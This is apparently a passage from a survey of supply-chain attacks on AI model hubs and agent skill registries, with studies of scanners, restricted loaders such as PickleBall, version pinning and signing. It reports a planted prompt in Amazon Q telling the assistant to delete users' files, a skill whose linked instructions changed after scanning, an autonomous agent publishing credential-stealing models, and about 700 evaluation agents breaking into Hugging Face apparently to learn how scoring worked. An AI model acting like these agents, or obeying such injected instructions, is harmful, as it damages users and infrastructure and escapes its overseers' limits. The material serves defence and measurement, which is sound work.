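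ClawHub had made these uploads easy by letting anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish a skill. After the reports, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub began automatically hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. Automatic hiding depends on users recognising an attack, and an attacker with a few spare accounts could use it to hide a legitimate competing skill. Within days, OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check every skill. ClawHub would block skills that VirusTotal classified as malicious and show a warning on suspicious ones.

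A malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp connected AI agents to Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. A developer unaffiliated with Postmark had copied the company's published code for this and put it on npm under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

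Koi Security discovered the change after its software detected a difference in the package's behaviour. The developer then deleted the package, but this didn't stop copies already installed. Koi Security estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, based on the download count and an assumption about how many downloaders were active users. The emails could have included password resets and invoices, and nothing would have appeared wrong when the agent sent them, because every message also reached its proper recipient.

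### Changes offered to an existing project

In July 2025, an attacker altered an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, without having to impersonate anyone. Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, where the attacker, an outsider with no special access, opened a pull request.

An outsider added a prompt to the code of Amazon's AI assistant extension without needing a reviewer's approval. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletins, the project's automatic build process ran in response to a pull request, and the outsider used it to obtain an access token. The token had permission to write to the repository, which the build didn't need, so the outsider could add the prompt directly. Amazon then included it in version 1.84.0 of the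 extension.

Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the prompt from running and that no customer had lost anything. It cancelled the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had wanted to expose Amazon's weak security, which might explain why the prompt didn't work. The update came from Amazon, so checking the publisher would not have warned users.

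In 2024, HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model file could steal the credentials of a Hugging Face bot. Hugging Face offered a service that converted pickle models to safetensors, and the bot then proposed the converted model to the owner as a pull request. The service had to open the pickle file to convert it, which allowed a malicious file to run code.

An attacker with those credentials could have sent pull requests to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. Owners had good reason to accept them, since the bot's job was to make their models safer. The proposed file could have been a valid safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights. HiddenLayer demonstrated the method but did not report that anyone had used it in an attack.

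### AI agents as contributors

In November 2026, JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent seemed to have made and published on its own. JFrog's post *The Agent That Robbed Itself* describes the case, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises it. On 24 November, a new account uploaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which was supposed to be a fine-tuned Llama model but contained code that steals credentials.

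The repository tried several routes to the user's machine:

- **Python files.** The configuration's `auto_map` entries pointed to malicious code, which ran if the user had turned on the remote-code flag.
- **Pickle files.** Two of them contained the same code. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block it by default.
- **Chat template.** It tried to escape from Jinja's restricted engine. This fails in `transformers`, but it could work on a server that uses the ordinary version of Jinja.

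Once running, the code collected the passwords and keys available to the program that had loaded the model. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks connections to unknown servers might still allow this traffic, because machines that load models need to contact Hugging Face.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it, apparently as a test. This published the agent's own secrets, including an API key, a database password and its list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a system built to carry out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server. A person presumably gave the agent its task, but JFrog couldn't identify them.

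The agent then uploaded nine faulty repositories, apparently to study how Hugging Face's software loads tokenizers. It published another model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, five hours after the first. This one had malicious Python files but no weights, so the hub had no pickle file to scan and gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from any other victim.

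The agent used only known techniques and made a mistake that an experienced attacker would probably have avoided. Its speed is more worrying, because within a few hours it had published a model that triggered no warning, and a person could run many such agents at once.

A malicious contribution can also harm the hub itself. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The company's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and this one used a Python loading script and a template in its configuration to run code on one of those servers. The agents then collected credentials and reached several of the company's internal systems over a weekend.

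The attackers got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models, and it checked that its published software packages were clean. Such a breach could have been far more serious than any single malicious repository, because every user relies on the hub to deliver files unchanged. Hugging Face blocked both routes the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens.

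Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked some requests because the log contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Unlike in the ARTEX case, nobody had intended to attack Hugging Face.

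### Limits of the reports

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. ReversingLabs, for example, notes that its own product flagged the nullifAI models. The basic findings are still credible, because many of the reports include file fingerprints and addresses that others can check, and the platform removed the material in most cases. The figures the reports choose to present call for more caution. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads, and a user also had to paste a strange command into PowerShell to become a victim of Mir2k.

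A high count of affected agents can also come from a harmless test. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a fake skill that reportedly reached 26,000 agents in June 2026. The skill was an experiment by the security firm AIR.

The reports probably overrepresent careless attackers. Pluto Security had the backup files, JFrog had the agent's leaked keys, and ClawHavoc's operators used one server for hundreds of skills. An attacker who avoided such mistakes and uploaded a single convincing model would be much harder to find. Even the crude nullifAI models seem to have stayed online for more than eight months.

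None of these attacks used a backdoor in a model's weights, although Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples to put one in an adapter. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it is simpler and pays sooner. Backdoors may also be harder to notice, because stolen passwords and unexplained mining leave evidence that an investigator can trace, while a coding assistant that occasionally writes an insecure line looks much like one that has made a mistake.

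## Tests of scanners and restricted loaders

Several of the attacks in the previous section got past Hugging Face's automatic checks. Researchers measure how often such checks fail by running them on models and plugins they have already sorted into harmless and malicious. Some of the checks are scanners, which inspect an item and report whether it looks malicious but don't stop the user from opening it. Others are restricted loaders, which open a file but allow only approved operations.

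### How the tools decide

| Method | What the tool does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions | Lists the functions a pickle file names, without running it, and looks for known dangerous ones such as `os.system` | Dangerous functions that nobody has added to the list |
| Permitted functions | Flags or blocks every function that isn't on a list | Misuse of a permitted function |
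| Malware signatures | Compares files with patterns from known malware | New malware, and harmful instructions in plain English |
| Static code analysis | Searches code and text for risky patterns, such as a password in a file | Whether the action suits the item's purpose |
| A language model's judgement | Reads instructions and scripts together and judges whether they fit the stated purpose | Harmful steps that look like ordinary ones |
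| Running in isolation | Opens or runs the item in a sandbox and records files, commands and connections | Behaviour that doesn't occur during the test |

If a popular library adds a function that can run commands, a list of forbidden functions misses it until somebody notices. A list of permitted functions blocks it from the first day, but also blocks any new function that legitimate models need.

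Many products combine several methods. Pandey and colleagues, for example, had a language model read each skill and also used fixed rules to search for four signs of danger, including invisible characters and passwords written into the files. They wanted those four results to be reproducible, which a language model's judgement may not be. When a verdict changed, their system generally accepted a more severe one automatically but held back every milder one until a person had reviewed it.

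None of these methods reliably detects a backdoor in a model's weights. Finding one requires the tests described in "Experiments with altered weights, adapters and merged models".

### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners that Hugging Face uses. Three are made for model files: Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, Picklescan, and a scanner from JFrog. The other two look for malware of any kind: ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and VirusTotal, which collects scan results from about 70 antivirus engines. OpenCSG uses only one scanner, the closed-source Gentel.

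Hugging Face shows scan results on the model's page but leaves users to interpret them. The page for `ner-english-fast`, the harmless model for finding names in text, warned that some of the model's imports were suspicious. To establish that the model was safe, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations by hand and check them against the source code of flair, the library that loads it. Few users could do this, and users who see many such warnings on popular models may learn to ignore them.

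### How PickleBall builds a list for each library

Kellas and colleagues developed PickleBall because PyTorch's weights-only loading has one short default list of allowed functions for every model. PickleBall is a restricted loader that builds a separate list for each library from its source code. The program that trained a model is usually unpublished, but the model has to fit the classes in the library that will load it, so those classes show which functions a benign model is likely to need.

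The analysis works as follows:

1. PickleBall puts the class of model that the library loads into a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks for a `__reduce__` method, which makes pickle call a function during loading.
3. If the class has this method, PickleBall permits pickle files to import and call the function that the method returns. It adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
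4. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits pickle files to import the class and create objects from it. It adds the class's subclasses, and the types of its attributes, to the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

Suppose a library's `Model` class has an attribute of class `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk. PickleBall permits `Model` under step 4 and finds `Tensor` among its attributes. It then permits the function that reads the weights under step 3. It doesn't permit `os.system`, because nothing in the library's model needs it, so a pickle file can't call `os.system` to run a command.

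PickleBall produces two lists, one of what a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For flair, it permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls, of which the tested models used 34 and 6. Both lists are therefore broader than necessary, but the list of calls, which matters more for security, is fairly short.

The analysis can also miss something a harmless model needs, because Python programs can add attributes to an object while they run. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall therefore substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing items were leftover training records that the models didn't use.

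### How many models load

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Other researchers' scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past existing scanners. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same answer as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

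| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches system calls | 44 of 84 (52.4%) | 0 of 252 |
| Weights-only loading | One permitted list | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

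PickleBall loaded 201 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for weights-only loading. The whole gain came from four libraries, including flair, where weights-only loading blocked all 95 models and PickleBall loaded 46. In the other twelve libraries, weights-only loading opened every model, while PickleBall failed on two that opened another pickle file during use.

Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because the models and the library gave the same component different names. Without YOLO, PickleBall's success rate would rise from 79.8% to 96% (182 of 189). The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models were in the sample, and the rate for text models was considerably higher.

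ModelScan missed five malicious models because they used functions that weren't on its list. The paper's table lists 16 false alarms for it, although one passage reports none. ModelTracer missed 40 malicious models because it raises an alert for only four system calls, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and doesn't treat reading or changing private files as a sign of malice.

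The two restricted loaders got perfect scores because all 84 malicious models relied on functions outside the permitted lists, which the loaders block. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful combination of permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. Pradhan and colleagues have since reported a kind of malicious pickle file that got past weights-only loading and, in tests on ten scanners, evaded detection 63% of the time.

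PickleBall is fast enough for everyday use. It took 9 to 30 seconds to analyse a library on a laptop, and it has to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. Loading a model took a median of 0.42 milliseconds longer than with the ordinary Python loader. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work. They also reused the weights-only list for PyTorch's own classes.

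The tool still matters because developers have not stopped using pickle. In March 2025, the popular repositories in which Kellas and colleagues found pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, but more than 400 million were from repositories with no safer copy. Downloads of pickle models were still rising. The original developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had published safetensors, but some fine-tuned copies came with an extra pickle file of training settings.

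The developer in the running example probably won't need PickleBall, even if her adapter is an old pickle file. Weights-only loading should be enough, because an adapter normally contains only blocks of numbers.

### Scanners for skills

Skills are harder to scan than pickle files because many skills need to run shell commands, while pickle models rarely do. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanning tools, in twelve configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones.

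Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real registries. The researchers used a language model to write another 3,214, covering combinations of attack and hiding place that are rare in practice. They took 27 more from the test files of existing scanners. An agent ran each generated skill in a closed container. The researchers kept a skill only if the records showed the intended harm, or if a second language model judged that its instructions had changed the agent's behaviour or that the agent had recognised and refused them. Two people checked 300 of the results and agreed with all of them.

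| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
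| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Adding a language model to the rules in Sentry's scanner raised its detection rate from 28.7% to 98.4% and its false-alarm rate from 13.7% to 23.4%. Adding one to Cisco's scanner nearly quadrupled its false-alarm rate. A language model can recognise that a skill for formatting text has no reason to read private keys, but it also flags harmless skills that install a helper program or ask for an access token. The last scanner in the table flagged harmless skills more than twice as often as malicious ones, so its warnings were misleading on this collection.

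Most scanners did worse when the attack was in the written instructions instead of the code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions. Cisco's static scanner caught 46.9% in code and 18.7% in instructions. Sentry's full scanner was an exception, catching 97.6% of the attacks in instructions.

On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9% and Snyk's to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. The real skills were much less varied, since two accounts had published 81% of them and most contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. A registry facing another campaign like ClawHavoc would benefit from VirusTotal, but a high detection rate on last year's attacks is weak evidence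 that a scanner would catch attackers who change methods.

VirusTotal's false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably an underestimate. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub and had passed its security checks. ClawHub blocks any skill that VirusTotal labels malicious, so skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged were very unlikely to be in the harmless group.

Guo and colleagues also tried eleven tools designed to find malicious software packages or stop prompt injection. None was usable on skills. Attention Tracker flagged every skill, harmless or malicious. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only six harmless skills but missed 87% of the malicious ones.

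### Three scanners on the same registry

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, nearly everything public on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several co-authors work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it examines | Share of skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for known malware | 7.75% |
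| Static analysis | Code and text, for risky patterns | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | 48.71% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 468 (0.69%). Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a warning from just one scanner. Koc and colleagues also compared the scanners in pairs. For each pair, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that at least one flagged.

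These overlap figures exaggerate the disagreement with SkillSpector, because a scanner that flags half of all skills can't overlap much with one that flags 7%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if it had flagged all of them. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so their overlap of 6.5% is better evidence that scanners find different things. Both flagged the same 586 skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

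ClawHub's ClawScan system combines the three results with information about the publisher and the skill's history, and a language model, usually GPT-5.5, gives the final verdict. ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. For example, ClawScan rated a known OpenClaw maintainer's remote-control skill for Roku televisions suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram and didn't make this clear.

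VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. Koc and colleagues explain that malware is usually in a skill's bundled code, while SkillSpector mainly examines the skill's instructions. That may not be the full explanation, because SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the clean skills but only about 7% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector may also have returned no result for some of the malicious skills, which the comparison counts as no warning.

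These verdicts can't establish which scanner is right, because no person checked them for the published dataset and ClawScan received the scanners' results before producing them. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) therefore had two people judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output. The reviewers marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, a broader standard than malice.

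Measured against those judgements, ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills of concern, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. They wrongly flagged 19%, 15% and 5% of the other skills, respectively. The reviewers would still have marked about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged as being of concern. These estimates apply to only the 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Even so, VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is far above the 0.1% in Guo and colleagues' test, partly because Xiong and Zhang also counted its "suspicious" results as flags.

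Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub that neither VirusTotal nor ClawScan had blocked. Two of them installed password-stealing programs on Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts involved.

### How often an alert is right

As with scans for backdoors in weights, the value of an alert depends on how rare malicious plugins are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 plugins is malicious and that a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a registry of 100,000 plugins:

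- 100 are malicious, and the scanner flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the scanner flags 1,998 of them.
- The scanner raises 95 + 1,998 = 2,093 alerts, of which 95 are right.

About 1 in 22 of the scanner's alerts (4.5%) flags a malicious plugin. A plugin with no alert is less likely than average to be malicious, since the scanner missed only 5 malicious plugins among the 97,907 it passed, or about 1 in 20,000. The alerts are useful for deciding what to examine next, but a registry that deleted every flagged plugin would remove about 21 harmless ones for each malicious one.

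All the scanners Guo and colleagues tested did worse than this imaginary one. About 80% of the alerts from Sentry's full scanner were correct, because half of the skills in the collection were malicious. If only 1 skill in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alert in 240 would be correct. The true figure on a registry might be better, because popular skills tend to have more powerful abilities and may set off more false alarms than typical skills.

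A registry could wait for two scanners to agree before acting. If the second scanner had the same error rates as the imaginary one and made its mistakes independently, the two would agree on about 90 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten joint alerts would be right. With the real scanners on ClawHub, though, requiring all three to agree would have caught at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them.

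The developer in the running example would probably get a warning about her Git skill. SkillSpector's most common warning is that a skill has more access than it needs, and ClawScan rated almost half of the skills with this warning as clean. She could learn about the skill's permissions from the warning, but very little about its author's intentions.

### A skill that passed before its instructions changed

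A scanner can check only the content available to it at the time of the scan, as AIR's experiment of June 2026, mentioned in the previous section, showed. The company made a skill presented as a tool for designing a landing page for the user's brand, got it into a popular skill marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. According to Constantin, every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe.

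The skill's files contained no harmful code. They directed the agent to follow a product's online documentation, as many legitimate skills do, but AIR controlled the web page and changed it after the scan. Agents that used the skill then followed the new instructions with their users' access rights. AIR kept the test harmless by collecting only email addresses. The figure of 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, comes from AIR, which sells security products.

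Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) examines the traces on GitHub, including the pull request that added the skill to a public collection and the review it received. The skill was still available there in September. Hoppe points out that its instructions would have been reasonable in an honest skill for a new product. The only thing wrong was the documentation address, which looked like it belonged to the product's maker. A reviewer could have found the problem by comparing that address with the maker's real website.

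ClawHub rescans active skills daily, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. This can catch an attacker who publishes a clean skill and later updates its files, but in AIR's test the files never changed. A scanner could also fetch the linked page, but it would check only what the page contained that day. Warning about every skill that takes instructions from an outside page would flag many legitimate skills that link to their own documentation.

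## How platforms and developers vet contributions

Hubs and users can also restrict who publishes, record exactly which files they use, and limit what those files can do when they run. These precautions don't depend on a scanner detecting an attack.

### Who may publish

Siddiq and colleagues compared the rules of five hubs as of October 2025. They read each hub's documentation and, where the source code was public, checked whether the software enforced the stated rules.

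| Hub | Who can publish | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Automatic scans of every upload | Scan results beside files, and a banner about the remote-code flag |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | A warning about the remote-code flag, but only after the download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
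| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt before a repository's code runs |
| OpenMMLab | Anyone whose pull request a maintainer accepts | Human review | None documented |

"None documented" doesn't always mean none. Pradhan and colleagues later listed one scanner on OpenCSG.

Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms who they are but doesn't mean that anyone has audited their models. The example code on model cards often sets the remote-code flag, and Siddiq and colleagues found no warning beside it. None of the five hubs provides a full sandbox for the custom code that runs when a user loads a model.

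Skill registries also vary in what they require of publishers. In March 2026, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub and SkillsDirectory required publishers to log in with a GitHub account. Skills.sh had no publishing step. It indexed a skill when someone with usage reporting turned on installed it through the registry's command-line tool, so an author could presumably list a skill by installing it. Holzbauer and colleagues say that ClawHub reviews uploads, while Li and colleagues say that the major marketplaces require no security review. The two groups may disagree only about whether automatic scanning counts as review.

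### What developers understand

Siddiq and colleagues also studied what developers write about the remote-code flag. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for the names of the two settings, `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. Two researchers removed posts that mentioned a setting only in passing, which left 612 items: 297 GitHub pull requests, 222 GitHub issues, 39 Hugging Face discussions, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. The team labelled each item with the concerns raised in it and grouped the labels into six themes, including compatibility, security and poor documentation.

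The two researchers' agreement on which posts were relevant was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 60% of posts by chance, a kappa of 0.50 means they agreed on 80%. A senior author settled the disagreements. The paper repeats this kappa when it discusses the labelling, so it isn't clear whether anyone measured agreement on the labels separately.

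The flag lets a repository's Python files run, but many developers believed it only lets the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a version and thought that choosing a revision turned the flag on, or vice versa. Some expected it to work the same way for every model and library. A developer with any of these beliefs could set the flag without realising that it gives a stranger's code access to their files.

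Other developers understood the risk and tried to avoid it. Some copied a repository and edited its files by hand so they wouldn't need the flag, but then had to maintain the copy themselves. Many asked for the model's code to be added to the official library, which would also mean that the library's maintainers had reviewed it.

The study is better evidence that these misunderstandings exist than of how common they are. About 85% of the items are GitHub issues and pull requests, so the sample mostly represents people who report faults or write code. People who set the flag, see the model work and never post about it wouldn't appear in it.

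There is less evidence on how people choose a model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined this on Hugging Face. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) summarize such work in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* and list incomplete records of origin, inconsistent performance claims and thin documentation as the main risks. Developers may therefore lack the information to choose carefully, even if they understand the settings well.

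### Fixing a version

Every saved state of a repository has an identifier calculated from its contents. Software that requests that identifier instead of the latest version gets the same files every time. For a single file, the user can record the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.

The email server postmark-mcp turned malicious in its sixteenth version. Pinning an earlier version would have protected its users, but pinning wouldn't have helped anyone who first installed the sixteenth. A pinned version can also be malicious from the start, as Mir2k's GGUF files were, or can send an agent to a web page that changes later, as AIR's test skill did. If a model's configuration loads Python code from another repository, the user has to pin that repository's version separately.

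Pinning software to one version also delays security fixes. A user who had pinned PyTorch to version 2.5.1 would have kept the critical flaw in weights-only loading until they switched to a newer version. Users who pin versions therefore have to review and adopt new ones from time to time, work that automatic updates avoid.

Few contributors seem to pin their dependencies to fixed versions. In Pandey and colleagues' study, almost all the skills with outside dependencies left at least one unpinned. Siddiq and colleagues list unpinned revisions among the unsafe habits that persist on Hugging Face despite its scans and warnings. Pinning is difficult on Skills.sh because the installer fetches whatever version is on GitHub at the time. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries store a permanent snapshot of each skill instead.

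### Signing

A hash is useful only if the user gets it from someone she trusts. Signing solves this by attaching the publisher's identity to the hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for models:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights.
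2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key, which only the publisher should have.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

A successful signature check shows that the files are the ones the key's owner signed, but not that they are safe. The owner of Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the repository that imitated OpenAI's, could have signed its malware. A user would have noticed the fraud only by checking whether the signature belonged to OpenAI.

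Private keys are a nuisance to manage, and publishers lose them or let them expire. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and gets a short-lived certificate. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its 2021 release, though these were for software in general.

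OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google and Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signed each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's account, so contributors had nothing new to learn. But anyone who took over an account could also get valid signatures in its owner's name. Users also have to trust Kaggle to sign what the contributor uploaded.

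A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack in which publishers had signed the weights but not the templates and other supporting files, so the attacker could change those files. Signing the whole repository and checking it before each use would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this practice is rare on open hubs.

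Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures made in 2023, before the OpenSSF format existed.

| Registry | Position on signing | Items signed | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Provides its own tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
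| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

One study found that contributors had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (saved changes) on Hugging Face, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the others failed. A signature also covers only one commit, and the commits before and after it may be unsigned.

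Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after well-known attacks or new government guidance. A registry's own rules had a much greater effect, and maintainers who had signed once usually continued. If the same is true of models, more reports of attacks won't get contributors to sign, but a requirement from Hugging Face might.

Some large publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, a signature only protects users if it is checked, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running models on servers still have to set up that check themselves.

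### Inventories and records of descent

A component inventory, or bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For a model, it might name the base model, training datasets, licence and software. It is mainly useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with good inventories can search them for every model trained on it. An inventory doesn't prove what went into a model, because whoever writes it can leave things out or lie.

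Erfan and colleagues tested how much of this information Hugging Face repositories contain. They used an automatic tool to generate an inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and score it for completeness. The mean score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

Even the score of 54.3 is generous, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields such as a serial number, and every inventory got all 20. The section on the model itself, which covers training data, limitations and safety risks, was only 19.5% complete on average. About 39% of the inventories named a dataset and 73% named a licence. The researchers made these inventories themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers provide one.

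Naming a parent model is not enough to establish where a model came from, because an uploader can enter any name. SLSA, a framework for ordinary software, has the build system record who ran a build and which instructions, settings and inputs it used. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that the build system signs this record. A similar record for a fine-tuned model could link the published weights to a particular base model and dataset, but it would not show that the dataset was clean.

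### Rebuilding a quantised copy

Quantised models are easier to verify than fine-tuned ones, because quantisation involves no training. If someone else can repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, the person who made the copy can't have altered the weights in any other way. Programmers already check ordinary software like this, and over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian could be rebuilt identically.

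Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether the conversions that produce GGUF files can be repeated. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the remaining 198, but none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release used to make the file, and none described how the file's maker had compiled llama.cpp.

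Those details affect the result. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation, rounding once, or in two, rounding twice, and the answers may differ in the last digit. During quantisation, the program tries several scales for each small block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one it keeps. Liu and Tsai found that, for this reason, standard versions of llama.cpp produced different files from the same model on an Apple processor and an Intel-type one. Turning off the combined operation made the files identical, with no measurable loss of quality.

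They then tried to rebuild eight published files of Qwen models, using the maker's own full-precision version and calibration data. They could reproduce only one from the information on the model cards. Most of the failures occurred because the maker had stored some parts of the model at higher precision than usual, which a name such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't show. After copying those choices from the published file and using the right processor settings, they reproduced seven of the eight, but they never found the settings for the last one.

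Liu and Tsai also recalculated one model's calibration data, which the program uses to identify the most important weights. They used the same text but got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A maker who wants others to be able to check a copy therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

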